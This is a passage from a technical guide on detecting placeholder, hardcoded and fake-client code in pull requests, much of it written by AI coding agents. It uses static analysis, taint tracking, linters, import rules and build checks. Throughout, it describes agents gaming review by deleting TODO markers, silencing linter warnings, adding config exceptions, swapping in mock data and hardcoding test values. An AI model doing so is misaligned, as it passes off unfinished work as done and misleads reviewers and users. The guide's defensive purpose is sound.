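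MAT's recall varied widely between projects. It found 93% of the admissions in ArgoUML, whose developers used TODO almost every time, but only 21% in jEdit, whose developers seldom used the standard tags. A team therefore can't assume that its own recall will be near the 65% average. The data also favour MAT somewhat, because the people who compiled them discarded Java documentation comments without a task tag, so untagged admissions in those comments never counted as misses.

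### What later detectors have added

Newer methods mostly improve recall. *Self-Admitted Technical Debt Detection Approaches* (Sutoyo and Capiluppi) reviewed 68 studies published between 2014 and 2024. Keyword and pattern methods typically had recall of 0.62 and precision of 0.79, compared with 0.76 and 0.83 for transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. These figures combine results from different datasets, so they are only a rough guide. Only seven of the studies offered a tool, and the reviewers could still obtain just three, so few of the methods are available to a working team.

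Detectors can also do much worse on unfamiliar comments. DebtHunter's creators reported 97.2% precision and 96.7% recall. When Islam, Opu and colleagues ran it on comments from test files for *A First Look at the Self-Admitted Technical Debt in Test Code* (2025), precision was 26% and recall was 58%. Retraining on such comments brought both to nearly 70%.

The same study compared MAT with language models on 9,614 comments, 137 of which admitted technical debt. MAT had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.61, which means it found about 84 of the 137 with about four false positives. GPT-5, in its best configuration, had a precision of 0.34 and a recall of 0.93, finding about 127 with roughly 250 false positives.

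GPT-5 wrongly flagged 250 of nearly 9,500 comments that contained no admission, which is less than 3%. At that rate, a pull request that adds 40 comments would produce about one false positive. That may be acceptable for a check on a single change if it finds most of the admissions that have no tag. The model is also several versions old by now, and it was given only the comment, without the code beside it.

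MAT missed a comment saying that a test was "kinda sorta wrong, but for testing's sake", and others explaining that a test was disabled until some feature arrived. Such admissions are a tiny share of untagged comments, but they can be a large share of all admissions because most comments have no tag. In the data of Islam and colleagues, fewer than 1% of the comments that MAT passed over were admissions, yet they made up 39% of all admissions. *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg* (2026), a study of Dockerfiles (the scripts that build software containers), justifies its keyword filter with a sample of 330 comments without keywords, of which only 1.83% admitted debt. Even at that low rate, the filter could miss a large share of the admissions.

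The researchers also excluded one project from that study's data because it contained hundreds of automatically generated code samples with the same TODO template. These samples accounted for 409 of the 1,024 admissions first found. A gate should likewise skip generated files.

### Comments about AI-written code

Al Mujahid and Imran (2026), in *TODO*, looked for admissions connected with AI. The paper's title begins "TODO: Fix the Mess Gemini Created", in the style of the comments it collects. They searched public Python and JavaScript code on GitHub for phrases such as "generated by ChatGPT" and found 6,540 different comments written between November 2022 and July 2025. Of these, 96 also contained one of the four task tags. After reading them, the researchers removed 15 false positives, ten in which nobody had actually used AI and five that admitted no debt. They sorted the other 81 by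 type:

| Type of debt | Comments | What the comment is about |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 33 | Poor structure or a temporary workaround |
| Requirement | 17 | Incomplete code |
| Test | 17 | Code that still needs testing |
| Defect | 11 | A known bug |
| Documentation | 3 | Missing or unreliable documentation |

Requirement debt is the type closest to a placeholder. In one example, somebody had commented out a function labelled "TODO created by Gemini", whose body only printed "TODO implement me". Requirement debt made up 21% of the 81 comments, compared with 14% in a collection from before AI assistants. Test debt also made up 21%, compared with 2% in the earlier collection. The sample is small, so these differences are suggestive at best.

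The study offers little evidence of how often agents admit to their own stand-ins, because people wrote most of the comments about code they got from a model. One developer wrote, "TODO: Does not work. It's just generated from ChatGPT". In 34 of the 81 comments, the developer was unsure whether the code was right and had put off checking it. In another 19, the AI had helped to reduce existing technical debt, for instance by writing tests. The search also required a task tag, so it would have missed any admission without one.

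Researchers have collected 525 comments admitting unfinished work from agent-written pull requests on GitHub and found them slightly more technically detailed than those written by people. That total doesn't show how many placeholders had no comment, which a team would need to know before relying on a search for such comments.

### What a marker search cannot find

Versions A and B of the shipping function run identically, but the search catches A and misses B. It also misses C, D, E and F unless their author left a word admitting that the work is unfinished. Without such words, it finds one faulty version in six. Recall figures such as MAT's 0.650 don't contradict this, because they measure the share of admissions found rather than the share of stand-in code found.

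*DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception in AI agents, includes two examples that a search for markers finds and one that it misses. In the first, a TODO comment sits above `raise NotImplementedError`. In the second, the function that the program calls has the same two lines, while a plausible implementation that nothing calls sits below it under a different name. The third is a function that should strip trailing zeros from a version number. Its only fault is a reversed comparison, which makes it leave 1.2.0 unchanged and cut 1.2.3 down to 1. It contains no marker, and its description still correctly states what it should do.

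### Whether to ban markers

A gate that blocks the merge on every marker is easy to add because the search is so simple, but an agent can pass it either by writing the missing code or by deleting the comment. Deleting the comment takes one edit and turns version A into version B, and the reviewer loses the only visible warning.

Banning constructs that fail, such as `raise NotImplementedError`, could do more harm. The quickest way to remove one is to return a value instead, and a function that returned nothing usable would then return a believable but made-up price.

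The evidence here on how often agents choose the second way is only indirect. *Reading Between the Code Lines* (2026) examined comments that admit security problems. Some described race conditions (faults that depend on the timing of events) and resource leaks that the study's static analysis tools had not flagged, and developers it surveyed said they used such comments to understand a weakness and its possible fixes. This is good evidence that deleting comments destroys information, but it doesn't show that a ban leads anyone to delete them.

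A team can test whether banning markers reduces unfinished code. It could report markers for a month without blocking anything, then block them for a month, and count the functions that only return a constant in each month. If the markers disappear but those functions don't, the ban has removed only the comments. Until a team has run this test, asking the author about a marker is safer than automatically failing the change, especially as some TODOs are legitimate and tracked.

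### Stubs that fail and stubs that return a value

An unfinished function does much less damage if it fails when called. Suppose `quote_shipping` contained only `raise NotImplementedError("live rates")`. Both shipping tests would fail, whatever price they expected. If the team merged it anyway, the first customer to reach the checkout would trigger an error, and the log would include the missing function's name. Version B has the same amount of working code, but it passes the one-kilo test and charges every customer 9.99 without an error.

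A Python function whose body is just `pass`, a statement that does nothing, falls between the two. *RealBench* (2026), a benchmark in which language models write whole repositories, found bodies like this among its failures. The function returns Python's empty value, `None`, with no error. The program may crash later elsewhere, or carry on if nothing uses the result. Searching for `pass` doesn't help much, because it has many ordinary uses.

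Tests can also miss a failing stub that the text search finds. If the agent had written `quote_shipping` exactly as in version G but left `raise NotImplementedError` inside the client's `get_rate` method, both tests would pass, because they replace the client with a test double and never run the real method.

An error handler can hide a stub's failure. If version E's handler surrounded that unfinished `get_rate`, it would catch the `NotImplementedError` along with every other error and return 9.99. Handlers this broad were the most common problem Liu and colleagues found in AI-written code, with 41,374 cases, or 8.5% of all the issues the AI tools had introduced. In one case, Claude Code wrote a handler in the web-archiving program ArchiveBox that ignored every error while loading a file.

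Kotlin gives some protection against this, because a handler for ordinary exceptions doesn't catch the error from `TODO()`. Only a handler that catches everything will hide it. In Python, `except Exception` is enough to hide the equivalent error. When the search finds a failing construct, the reviewer should therefore check whether any handler further up the call chain would replace the error with a value.

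## Static and dataflow analysis of functions that ignore their inputs

Version B of the shipping function takes a weight and a postcode but returns 9.99 whatever they are. It has no marker for a text search to find, but a tool can detect from the source code that it ignores its inputs, without running the function or knowing what delivery should cost. Versions C and D use their inputs, so catching them requires a different check that traces whether the price comes from the carrier.

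### What it means to ignore an input

A function ignores an input if changing that input, with everything else held fixed, can never change the result. For a price function f with weight w and postcode p, ignoring the weight means:

f(w₁, p) = f(w₂, p) for all weights w₁ and w₂ and every postcode p

Security researchers call this property noninterference. Goguen and Meseguer defined it in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982) for systems with several users. One group of users doesn't interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

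Smith's *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis* gives a version for single programs, in which some variables are secret and the rest are public. If any two runs that start with the same public values also end with the same public values, even when their secret values differ at the start, nobody who sees the public values can learn anything about the secrets.

For a program that handles secrets, noninterference is the goal. For a function that is supposed to use its inputs, it is a fault.

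If changing an input changes the result, two runs are enough to prove that a function uses that input, but equal results don't prove that the function ignores it. Version C returns 9.99 for almost every parcel, so someone could try hundreds of inputs without finding the one that gives 14.79. Sabelfeld and Myers (2003) explain in *Language-Based Information-Flow Security* that no single run can establish confidentiality, because it is a property of all possible executions together. Analysing the source code can cover all possible executions at once.

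### From source code to a backward slice

A tool can approximate the property in four steps:

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, which shows the function's parameters, conditions and return statements.
2. Find the data dependences. A statement depends on an earlier one if it uses a variable that the earlier one set and the program can get from one to the other without setting the variable again.
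3. Find the control dependences. A statement depends on a condition if the outcome of the condition decides whether the statement runs.
4. Start from each return statement and follow the dependences backwards, collecting everything on the way. The collection is the backward slice.

A parameter that is not in the slice of any return statement can't affect the result. *HoRStify* (2023), a security analyser for smart contracts, builds on a proof that slicing is correct in this sense for any programming language. The combined map of dependences is usually called a program dependence graph, and *HoRStify* uses that name too.

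Version B gives the shortest possible slice:

```python
def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode):
    return 9.99
```

The returned value is a literal, so the return statement has no data dependences. It also runs every time, so it doesn't depend on any condition. The slice therefore contains only the return statement, which means the function ignores both parameters.

Version D needs both kinds of dependence:

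```python
def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode):
    price = 4.99 + 1.20 * weight_kg
    if postcode.startswith("1"):
        price += 3.80
    return price
```

The weight reaches the result through a data dependence. The postcode affects the result only by determining whether the function adds 3.80. Security researchers call this an implicit flow. In Smith's example, a program leaks the last bit of a secret number by setting a public variable to 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd. A tool that followed only data dependences would wrongly report that version D ignores the postcode.

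Dependence graphs include every influence that might exist, even some that are impossible in practice. In security work this causes false positives, because the tool reports leaks along paths that no run can take. *Automated Abstraction Refinement for Information Flow Security in Embedded Systems* (Becker-Kupczok, Ernst and Herber, 2026) reduces them by repeating the analysis in more detail whenever a suspicious path appears. In a search for ignored inputs, the same imprecision hides faults. If version B returned `9.99 + 0 * weight_kg`, the slice would include the weight even though it doesn't affect the result. *Abstract Program Slicing* (2016) describes a similar gap between the definition of a slice and the way most tools compute one. An input's absence from the slice is therefore strong evidence that the function ignores it, but finding the input there is only weak evidence that the function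 uses it.

Input checks cause the same problem in ordinary code:

```python
def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode):
    if weight_kg <= 0:
        raise ValueError("weight must be positive")
    return 9.99
```

The return statement runs only if the weight passes the check, so the weight is in the slice. Yet every valid parcel costs 9.99. Smith's definition handles this case correctly because it compares only runs that finish successfully. A tool for finding stubs can do the same by ignoring conditions whose only effect is to raise an error.

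### Rules that linters already have

Smith wrote that information-flow analysis had made little practical impact despite much research. Everyday linters don't compute slices from return values, but they have simpler rules for some of the same faults. Their defaults can change between versions, so a team should check its own configuration.

| Fault | Rule | Default | Effect on stand-ins |
|---|---|---|---|
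| Unused parameter | Pylint `unused-argument` | On | Reports both parameters in A and B |
| | Ruff `ARG001` | Off | Reports both parameters in A and B |
| | ESLint `no-unused-vars` | In the recommended set | Skips an unused parameter if the function uses a later one |
| | `unparam` for Go | Off in golangci-lint | Skips functions that look like stubs |
| Same value from every return | SonarQube `S3516` | In the default profile | Needs at least two return statements, so it misses A and B |
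| Unreachable code | Pylint `unreachable` | On | Reports code after a `return` |
| | ESLint `no-unreachable` | In the recommended set | Reports code after a `return` |
| Empty body | ESLint `no-empty-function` | Off | Accepts an empty function that contains a comment |
| Swallowed exception | Pylint `broad-exception-caught` | On | Reports the handler in E |
| | ESLint `no-empty` | In the recommended set | Reports an empty `catch` block, but not one that returns a value |

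Some of these rules skip stubs on purpose. `unparam` is designed to find leftover parameters in finished code, where a stub would be a false positive. The SonarQube rule looks for functions whose branches all return the same value, which is usually a mistake. A team looking for substitution can't assume from a rule's name that it will report version B.

Pylint's unused-argument rule does report it, and it is on by default. But the rule checks only whether the function mentions the parameter, so one log line is enough to silence it:

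```python
def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode):
    log.info("Quoting %s kg to %s", weight_kg, postcode)
    return 9.99
```

If the tool assumes that logging never fails, a slice from the return statement would leave out the log line and still show that the function ignores both inputs.

An agent can also silence the rule by renaming the parameter to `_weight_kg`, because a leading underscore usually marks a deliberately unused name in Python, or by adding a comment that suppresses the warning. *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* describes guidance that lets the agent decide whether to fix a warning or suppress it. The command-line checker *unfaked* looks for suppressions on the lines a change adds, but it treats a suppression that names a specific rule as minor and hides it unless the user asks for more detail. A new suppression of an unused-argument warning deserves more attention,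 because it may be the only sign that a function ignores an argument.

Rules for unreachable code help when an agent writes the real call and then bypasses it. If `return 9.99` comes directly before `return carrier.get_rate(weight_kg, postcode)`, Pylint reports the second line as unreachable. The unused-argument rule does not flag the function, because the unreachable line still uses both parameters. If the agent instead puts the fixed price under `if USE_TEST_RATES:` and sets that flag to `True` at the top of the file, simple unreachable-code rules also miss the bypass. SonarSource's *When linting is not enough* uses a similar case, a condition that is always true, to explain why detecting some faults requires a model of every path through a function.

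Newer tools target AI-written code directly. *AI-SLOP Detector* has 27 pattern checks, including `return_constant_stub`, `return_none_placeholder`, `pass_placeholder` and `empty_except`. The first matches version B exactly. None of the 27 checks matches version D, because none traces where a returned value came from.

Another such tool, *auditor*, separates findings it can decide automatically from candidates that a person or agent has to judge, and only the first group can fail a build. That would be a sensible way to treat constant returns, since some functions legitimately return a constant. Its dead-code rule looks for definitions that nothing in the repository uses, but it covers only constants and names marked as private, and it counts a name inside a string as a use. In versions A to D, the file creates the carrier client and no production code calls it. The rule might miss the client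 even if its name were private, because the tests contain the string `"shipping.carrier"`. Searching the production code for `carrier.` takes a few seconds and shows whether anything calls the client.

Real Python's *How to Review AI-Generated Python Code Efficiently* recommends running Ruff, mypy, Bandit and pytest before reading the code. Version D would pass all four checks, because its style and types are fine, it contains no security risk and its tests succeed.

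### Whether the answer comes from the claimed source

The pull request promised the carrier's live rates, so the price should depend on the carrier's response as well as on the weight and postcode. Taint tracking, a form of dataflow analysis, can check this. Security teams normally use it to find dangerous paths. They name a source, such as a web form, and a sink, such as a database command, and the tool reports any path by which data could get from the source to the sink.

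For a claimed integration, the alarm has to work the other way round and go off when no path exists:

```text
source:  the result of any call to carrier.get_rate
sink:    any value that quote_shipping returns
report:  quote_shipping, if no path leads from the source to the sink
```

CodeQL, GitHub's language for querying code, can query for the missing path directly. Semgrep reports the paths it finds, so a script would have to treat an empty result as a failure. None of the checkers described above offers such a query, and the results below are inferred from how taint tracking works. The last column shows a stricter query that requires a path to every return statement.

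| Version | Result depends on the inputs | Some returned value comes from the carrier | Every returned value comes from the carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | No | No | No |
| C | Yes | No | No |
| D | Yes | No | No |
| E | Yes | Yes | No |
| F | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Versions C and D pass the input check, but no data from the carrier reaches their results. Version E passes both basic checks because its normal path returns the carrier's price. The stricter query finds version E's second return statement, where 9.99 is hardcoded. That query would also report a legitimate shop rule, such as free delivery above a certain order value, so someone has to review each result.

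Version F passes even the stricter query, because its `quote_shipping` is identical to the genuine one. To catch it, the query would need to treat the carrier's network reply as the source and follow the call into `CarrierClient`, where the fake returns a price without receiving one.

The source check should follow only data dependences, although the input check needs control dependences too. Consider a function that calls the carrier and throws the answer away:

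```python
def quote_shipping(weight_kg, postcode):
    carrier.get_rate(weight_kg, postcode)
    return 4.99 + 1.20 * weight_kg
```

A text search finds the call to `get_rate`, and a test that requires one such call passes. A tool that counted control dependences could also report that the result depends on the carrier, since the second line runs only if the first doesn't fail. Tracking only data dependences shows that the carrier's price never reaches the customer. However, it also causes false alarms on code that uses a response only to make a decision, such as a function that returns "yes" or "no" after checking with the carrier whether it delivers to an address.

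A function that passes the source check still needs the input check. For example, a function that returns `carrier.get_rate(1, "10115")` passes the source check because it gets a live price from the real carrier, but it fails the input check because the price is always for sending one kilo to the same postcode.

The main drawback is that somebody has to name the source for each pull request. "The carrier's response" is specific to this one, and in the next the source may be a database lookup or a calculation. A team that already lists the claims in a change can write one query for each important claim, but no single rule covers them all.

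### Literals that also appear in the tests

A script can automate the comparison between the values in a function and those in its tests. It extracts the literals from the changed production code and from the tests, and prints those that appear in both. For Python it needs only a few lines:

```python
import ast

def literals(path):
    tree = ast.parse(open(path).read())
    return {(type(node.value).__name__, node.value)
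            for node in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(node, ast.Constant)}

print(literals("shipping.py") & literals("test_shipping.py"))
```

The script records each literal's type so that the number 1 doesn't match the text "1". It reads whole files, which is fine for new ones. For an edited file, it can compare each literal's line number with the lines the diff added.

On the shipping function, the script prints 9.99 for versions A, B and E. For version C it prints 9.99, 14.79, 1, 5 and "10115", which are all the inputs and expected prices in the two tests. It prints nothing for G, the genuine version, or for D, whose values 4.99, 1.20 and 3.80 appear in neither test. For F, the output depends on what its fake returns.

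A person needs to judge each match. Small numbers, currency codes and HTTP status codes appear in both production code and tests for good reasons, and a test for an error message will repeat the message. A match is more suspicious if the production code returns the value, and more suspicious still if the test's inputs appear next to it, as in version C. An unusual number such as 14.79 is stronger evidence than 1 or 200. If a published tariff contains the price, the match is probably legitimate.

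The check is easy to avoid, either by storing the price as 1479 cents and dividing by 100 or by moving the table to a data file that the script doesn't read. It is best at finding stand-ins that nobody tried to hide. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI auditor the broader task of looking for hard-coded expected values and special treatment of tested inputs.

### Evidence on detection rates

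The open-source tool swarm-orchestrator audits TypeScript and JavaScript pull requests. Kinnard, who maintains it, reports in *Catching the shortcuts AI coding agents take to look done* that it flagged 67 of 72 known-bad pull requests from 12 repositories, while Semgrep and ESLint together produced one finding.

The article doesn't explain how the 72 pull requests were chosen or who decided that they were bad. It reproduces a project status line that lists only four confirmed cheats in real pull requests.

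The comparison with ordinary analysers may also be less one-sided than it looks. In a second article, *AI wrote the PR. How do you know it actually works?*, Kinnard describes two faulty pull requests from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, that both analysers missed. That comparison used 210 Semgrep rules and ESLint's security rules, which look for dangerous code such as injection flaws. One fault was an empty `catch` block that discarded every error. ESLint's `no-empty` rule reports empty blocks, so a team using ESLint's recommended rules would probably have seen it. If the comparison on all 72 used the same security rules, it shows little about how the auditor compares with a normal linter configuration.

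A separate benchmark has a clearer design. The release notes in devops-actions' *Falsifying Swarm Orchestrator* (2026) describe a script that inserted one labelled fault into each of 300 real pull requests that the project presumed clean. The auditor found 253 of the faults (84%) across twelve categories. The count doesn't depend on anyone's judgement because the location of each inserted fault is known.

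The two hardest of the twelve categories are changes that don't achieve their stated goal and a kind of cheating with mocks. No structural check could recognise either, and the auditor initially found none of their 50 examples. After the project added a language model as a judge, the auditor found 20, or 40%. If those 20 are part of the 253, it found 233 of the other 250 faults, or 93%. The 40% rate is more relevant to disguised placeholders, because a change that doesn't achieve its goal is the closest category to version D.

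Inserted faults also tend to make the tool look better than it is. The same project wrote the checks and chose the faults, so the faults are likely to have the shapes the checks look for. DeepSource makes a related criticism of commercial review tools in *Every AI code review vendor benchmarks itself, and wins*. It considers bugs reconstructed from real fixes better than artificial ones, and points out that a benchmark with one known bug per pull request measures only whether the tool finds that bug. DeepSource sells a competing product, but the criticism applies here too.

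The project also has difficulty with false alarms. In a pilot on 18 pull requests, the auditor produced 0.11 false alarms per pull request, or two in total. But according to the release notes, its structural checks flag too many normal pull requests at scale. The project requires 90% precision before a check may block a merge, and no check had reached it. An AI had labelled the 205 real pull requests in the project's main collection, and human review of those labels was still pending.

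More importantly, these figures don't measure the analysis in this section. The eight checks that run by default look for faults such as weakened tests, unfinished renames, swallowed errors and mocks of modules that don't exist. Kinnard's list includes no check for constant returns or ignored inputs. The default checks would find nothing to match in a JavaScript translation of versions B, C or D, and they would probably also miss the handler in version E because it isn't empty.

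The evidence is better on how much ordinary linters report. Liu and colleagues ran Pylint, ESLint and Semgrep on AI-written commits and found 484,366 new issues. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, which are signs of poor structure that don't necessarily make the program wrong. Depending on the coding tool, between 7.5% and 14.8% of commits introduced at least one issue, so the affected commits averaged more than ten each. An unused-argument warning on a stub could easily get lost among them. Many warnings also go unheeded, since 22.7% of the issues the researchers tracked were still in the latest version of the code. The study can't provide a detection rate for stand-ins, because nobody knows how many the commits contained.

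A team can test how well its lint rules work in an afternoon. It could take 50 working functions that fetch or calculate something, replace each body with one that returns a constant, and count how many the linter reports. It could also run the rules on the last hundred merged pull requests to estimate how many false alarms to expect. The test with constants covers only crude stubs, so the team should also write a few stand-ins like version D.

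### What static analysis cannot decide

No tool can always determine whether a function ignores an input. For any program P, one can write a function that takes a number n, runs P for at most n steps, and returns 1 if P has finished and 0 if it hasn't. The result depends on n unless P runs forever, in which case the function returns 0 for every n. A tool that could always detect ignored inputs could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. Real tools have to approximate, so a stub-finding tool that avoids false alarms will miss some ignored inputs.

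Few shipping functions are that contrived, and a more common difficulty is working out which code a call will run. In Python, `carrier.get_rate` runs whatever method the `carrier` object has at that moment. In version F, that object is either the real client or the fake, depending on a server setting. *Unveiling the Power of Intermediate Representations for Static Analysis* (2024) notes that dependence graphs covering several functions benefit from a more accurate call graph, which shows which functions call which. When the tool can't determine which client the call will use, it usually includes both, and the real client's path is then enough for version F to pass.

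The analysis is also limited to the code it can read. Suppose `quote_shipping` sends a request to the shop's own pricing service, where a stub in another repository, perhaps in another language, always returns 9.99. In the shop's repository, the inputs go into the request and the price comes from the reply, so both checks pass. The analysis can miss invented prices in the same way if a set-up script loads them into a database.

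Even a perfect dependence analysis would show only that an input or a source affects the result, not that it does so correctly. A function that sends the weight in grams instead of kilograms passes both checks. So does one that uses the formula from version D for ordinary parcels and queries the carrier only for those over 30 kg, because one real path is enough to pass. pickuma's *Building a Linter for the Bugs AI Coding Agents Actually Make* cites an analysis in which misinterpretations of the request made up 20.77% of the bugs in code written by language models. Such code is valid and uses its inputs, so a linter has no pattern to match. Finding the fault requires a test of the intended behaviour or a reviewer who knows what the function should do.

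## Keeping test doubles and fake clients out of production code

In version F of the shipping function, the fault is in the client that `quote_shipping` calls. Suppose the shop keeps its code in a Python package called `shop`. An agent might write the client like this, in `shop/clients.py`:

```python
from shop.http import HttpCarrier
from shop.tests.fakes import FakeCarrier

class CarrierClient:
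    def __init__(self, key=None):
        self.backend = HttpCarrier(key) if key else FakeCarrier()

    def get_rate(self, weight_kg, postcode):
        return self.backend.get_rate(weight_kg, postcode)
```

`HttpCarrier` sends requests to the carrier. When the client has no key, it uses `FakeCarrier` instead, which takes its prices from a small table. A team can either keep `FakeCarrier` out of the release or stop the program from using it.

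### How fakes get into production

This example combines two routes. The second line imports a fake from the test folder, which the Test Smell Catalog lists as *Test Dependency In Production*. The code then uses that fake when `key` is left at its default of `None` and the environment variable is missing.

An agent can also define `FakeCarrier` among the production files, so that nothing imports from the test folder. People sometimes do this and say so in the commit title. For example, the public GitHub commit *Replace Real Optimizely Client With Mock* moved a mock client into the project's library and used it in place of the real one.

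Sample data can also reach production. If the fake reads its prices from `sample_rates.json`, the packaging tool may include that file in the release, where production code can load it without using a fake class.

The best-documented accidents involve test keys and test tools, not fake clients. Binarly's security advisory *BRLY-2024-005* describes hundreds of devices that used a test key as the root of trust for Secure Boot, the feature that lets a computer start only trusted software. The firmware company AMI had generated the key, probably as an example for device makers. Binarly (2025) says it noticed the problem because the key contained the text "DO NOT TRUST - AMI Test PK". According to the vulnerability coordinators at CERT/CC, no software safeguard checked for this warning, so it had no effect on the devices.

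Verichains' *Silo Finance Incident* attributes a significant loss of funds to test code or assumptions left in a live deployment.

The closest case to version F is much less well documented. AI Productivity repeats a developer's account of Claude Code substituting mock data for a failing connection, which nobody noticed for three days. This second-hand anecdote illustrates the fault but doesn't show how common it is.

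### Build systems that separate test code

Some build systems can block test code from a release. Bazel, for example, has a `testonly` attribute for targets, the units it builds, such as a library or a server. According to Bazel's *Common definitions*, only tests and other `testonly` targets may depend on a target marked `testonly`. If the server target `//shop:server` depended on a `testonly` fake, the build would fail with an error beginning "non-test target '//shop:server' depends on testonly target".

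The rule works only if targets are labeled correctly. Aspect shows how to make all of a folder's targets `testonly` by default, but points out that a single target can override this with `testonly=False` and that people who add new packages may not know to set the default. An agent can also avoid the error by removing `testonly` from the fake, so a reviewer should question any change to that attribute.

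According to Bazel's documentation, a fake that is also useful in integration tests of the real server should probably not be marked `testonly`, because everything that depends on it would then have to be `testonly` too. Code that always overrides normal behaviour should definitely be marked. `FakeCarrier` could reasonably be left unmarked, and Bazel would then allow version F.

Maven, a Java build tool, does something similar with separate classpaths, the lists of places where Java looks for code. As ZetCode's *Dependency scopes* shows, a library with `test` scope is available when compiling and running tests but not when compiling or running the main program. Maven also leaves out the classes in the test folder when it compiles the main code, so production code that imports one of them or a test-scoped mock library doesn't compile. Gradle's equivalent of `test` scope is `testImplementation`.

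But a developer has to set `test` scope explicitly. Oracle's *Mastering Maven dependency basics* quotes the official rule that a library with no stated scope gets `compile` scope, which puts it on every classpath and passes it on to dependent projects. Maven's dependency analysis can list libraries that only the tests use but that lack `test` scope. Some entries need judgement. In a complaint in Apache Maven's *Non-test scoped and transitive dependencies in compile scope*, the tests used a library directly, and the production code needed it only through another library.

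In Go, a file that starts with the build tag `//go:build fakes` is compiled only when someone builds with `-tags fakes`. If a Go translation of version F defined `FakeCarrier` in such a file, an ordinary build would fail whenever production code mentioned it, because the name would be undefined. The fake could still reach production if a release script set the tag.

Python has no such separation by default, and a team can't leave its main mocking library, `unittest.mock`, uninstalled because it comes with the language. A team can still remove test code and other libraries and see what breaks. A Wikimedia team working in PHP did this by uninstalling its test dependencies and then running a static analyser. The check needed an extra container image, and the analyser's version could drift from the one in the repository. The team decided to replace the check with import rules.

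### Import rules

An import rule lists which parts of a program may not import which others, and a tool checks it by reading the code. Import Linter does this for Python. The following configuration is enough to catch version F as written above:

```ini
[importlinter]
root_package = shop

[importlinter:contract:no-test-code]
name = Shipping doesn't import test code
type = forbidden
source_modules =
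    shop.shipping
forbidden_modules =
    shop.tests
```

The command `lint-imports` then marks the contract as "BROKEN" and prints the violation:

```text
Shipping doesn't import test code
---------------------------------

shop.shipping is not allowed to import shop.tests:

-   shop.shipping -> shop.clients (l.2)
    shop.clients -> shop.tests.fakes (l.2)
```

The file containing `quote_shipping` contains no reference to the tests, but the tool still finds the fault because this type of contract follows indirect imports by default, according to Import Linter's *Forbidden*. The numbers in brackets are line numbers, so a reviewer can go straight to the import in `clients.py`. A full configuration would list every production module as a source. This type of contract can also forbid external packages, but only whole ones, so banning `unittest.mock` means banning all of `unittest`.

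Other languages have similar tools:

| Tool | Language | How a team states the rule | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import Linter | Python | A `forbidden` contract | Imports listed under `ignore_imports` |
| ArchUnit | Java | `noClasses()` in one package should depend on classes in another | Violations that match a line in its ignore file |
| dependency-cruiser | JavaScript | A forbidden path between folders | Test files outside the folders named in the rule |
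| ESLint's *no-restricted-imports* | JavaScript | A list of module names or patterns | Dynamic imports, which load a module while the program runs |

ArchUnit is useful even where Maven already separates the test folder, because it checks compiled classes and can stop the rest of the program from using a package of fakes that sits among the production files. In dependency-cruiser, `depcruise --init` generates a starting rule against production code that relies on development-only libraries. For ESLint, nebrius' ready-made rule *no-test-imports-in-prod* reports imports of test files and of helpers with names like `_testOnlyHelper`.

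A label in the code is weaker than any of these. Java developers can mark a method with the *TestOnly* annotation, but according to its documentation, this doesn't prevent production code from using the method, and developers won't see a warning unless their editor supports it.

An agent that can edit the configuration can add an exception instead of removing the import. The team should therefore require a named person to approve changes to the configuration files.

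### Fakes chosen while the program runs

If the agent moves `FakeCarrier` into `shop/clients.py`, the import rule passes. Both clients are now production code, and a server setting determines which one the program uses. The simplest defence is to make the program stop when the setting is missing.

The program needs to reject both a missing and an empty `CARRIER_KEY`, because either can select the fake client. Removing the default from `key=None` doesn't catch a missing variable, because `os.environ.get("CARRIER_KEY")` still passes `None` explicitly. `os.environ["CARRIER_KEY"]` raises an error when the variable is missing, but it accepts an empty value.

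It should also check which client it has created:

```python
def check_carrier():
    if not os.environ.get("CARRIER_KEY"):
        raise RuntimeError("CARRIER_KEY is not set")
    if type(carrier.backend) is not HttpCarrier:
        raise RuntimeError("quotes do not come from the carrier")
```

The second test checks `carrier.backend` because `carrier` is a `CarrierClient` in both cases. It specifies the one class the server may use, so it catches a fake whatever its name. It compares the exact class because Python's more common `isinstance` check would accept a fake written as a subclass of `HttpCarrier`.

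The production server should call this function before it accepts requests. Putting the check at the top of `shipping.py` would make the unit tests fail on any machine without a key, which would tempt somebody to remove it. Some client libraries have their own checks. Fern (2026), which generates client libraries, added one in June that raises an error when required login parameters are missing.

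A reviewer can try something even simpler before the merge, which is to ask for a quote with no key:

```sh
env -u CARRIER_KEY python -c \
  'from shop.shipping import quote_shipping
print(quote_shipping(20, "80331"))'
```

Only version G, the genuine one, stops with an error. The other six print a price because versions A to D don't need the carrier, version E hides the error, and version F uses its fake. The command takes a few seconds and needs no account with the carrier. A price printed without credentials is strong evidence of substitution, unless the program legitimately stores recent quotes or reads its key from somewhere else. An error is much weaker evidence that the program calls the carrier, because an agent could add a key check to the formula in version D and still never call it.

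### Inspecting the built package

Import rules read the source code, but customers run the built package, which can contain files that no production module imports. A build server can create the package for each pull request and search it. A Python wheel, the standard package format, is a zip file, so one line lists any suspicious file names:

```sh
unzip -l dist/*.whl | grep -iE 'tests/|mock|fake|sample'
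```

If a server ships as a container image, the team should also list the libraries installed in the image, because they may include a test library even if the shop's own package is clean.

Test files left in production can be a security risk even if the application never uses them. PHPUnit, a testing framework for PHP, used to include a file that ran any code sent to it. Bram.us' *PHPUnit* (2020) points out that attackers should never have been able to reach it, because PHPUnit doesn't belong on a production server and its folder should not be public. Many teams evidently deployed it in a public folder anyway. The first remedy in Gentoo's *GLSA 201711-15* (2017) is to remove PHPUnit from production. Attackers are still looking for the file, and the vulnerability database GCVE lists 322 attempts in 90 days on sensors in Turkey, the latest on November 6, 2026.

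Checking file names won't find sample records inside an ordinary data file, so a team can put a distinctive string, such as `SAMPLE-NOT-FOR-RELEASE`, in every sample record and fail the build if the package contains it. The Secure Boot key had such a string, and a search for it before release would have found the problem. Binarly (2024) described another test key in September 2024 and then added a scan of firmware images to its product.

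### Fakes with ordinary names

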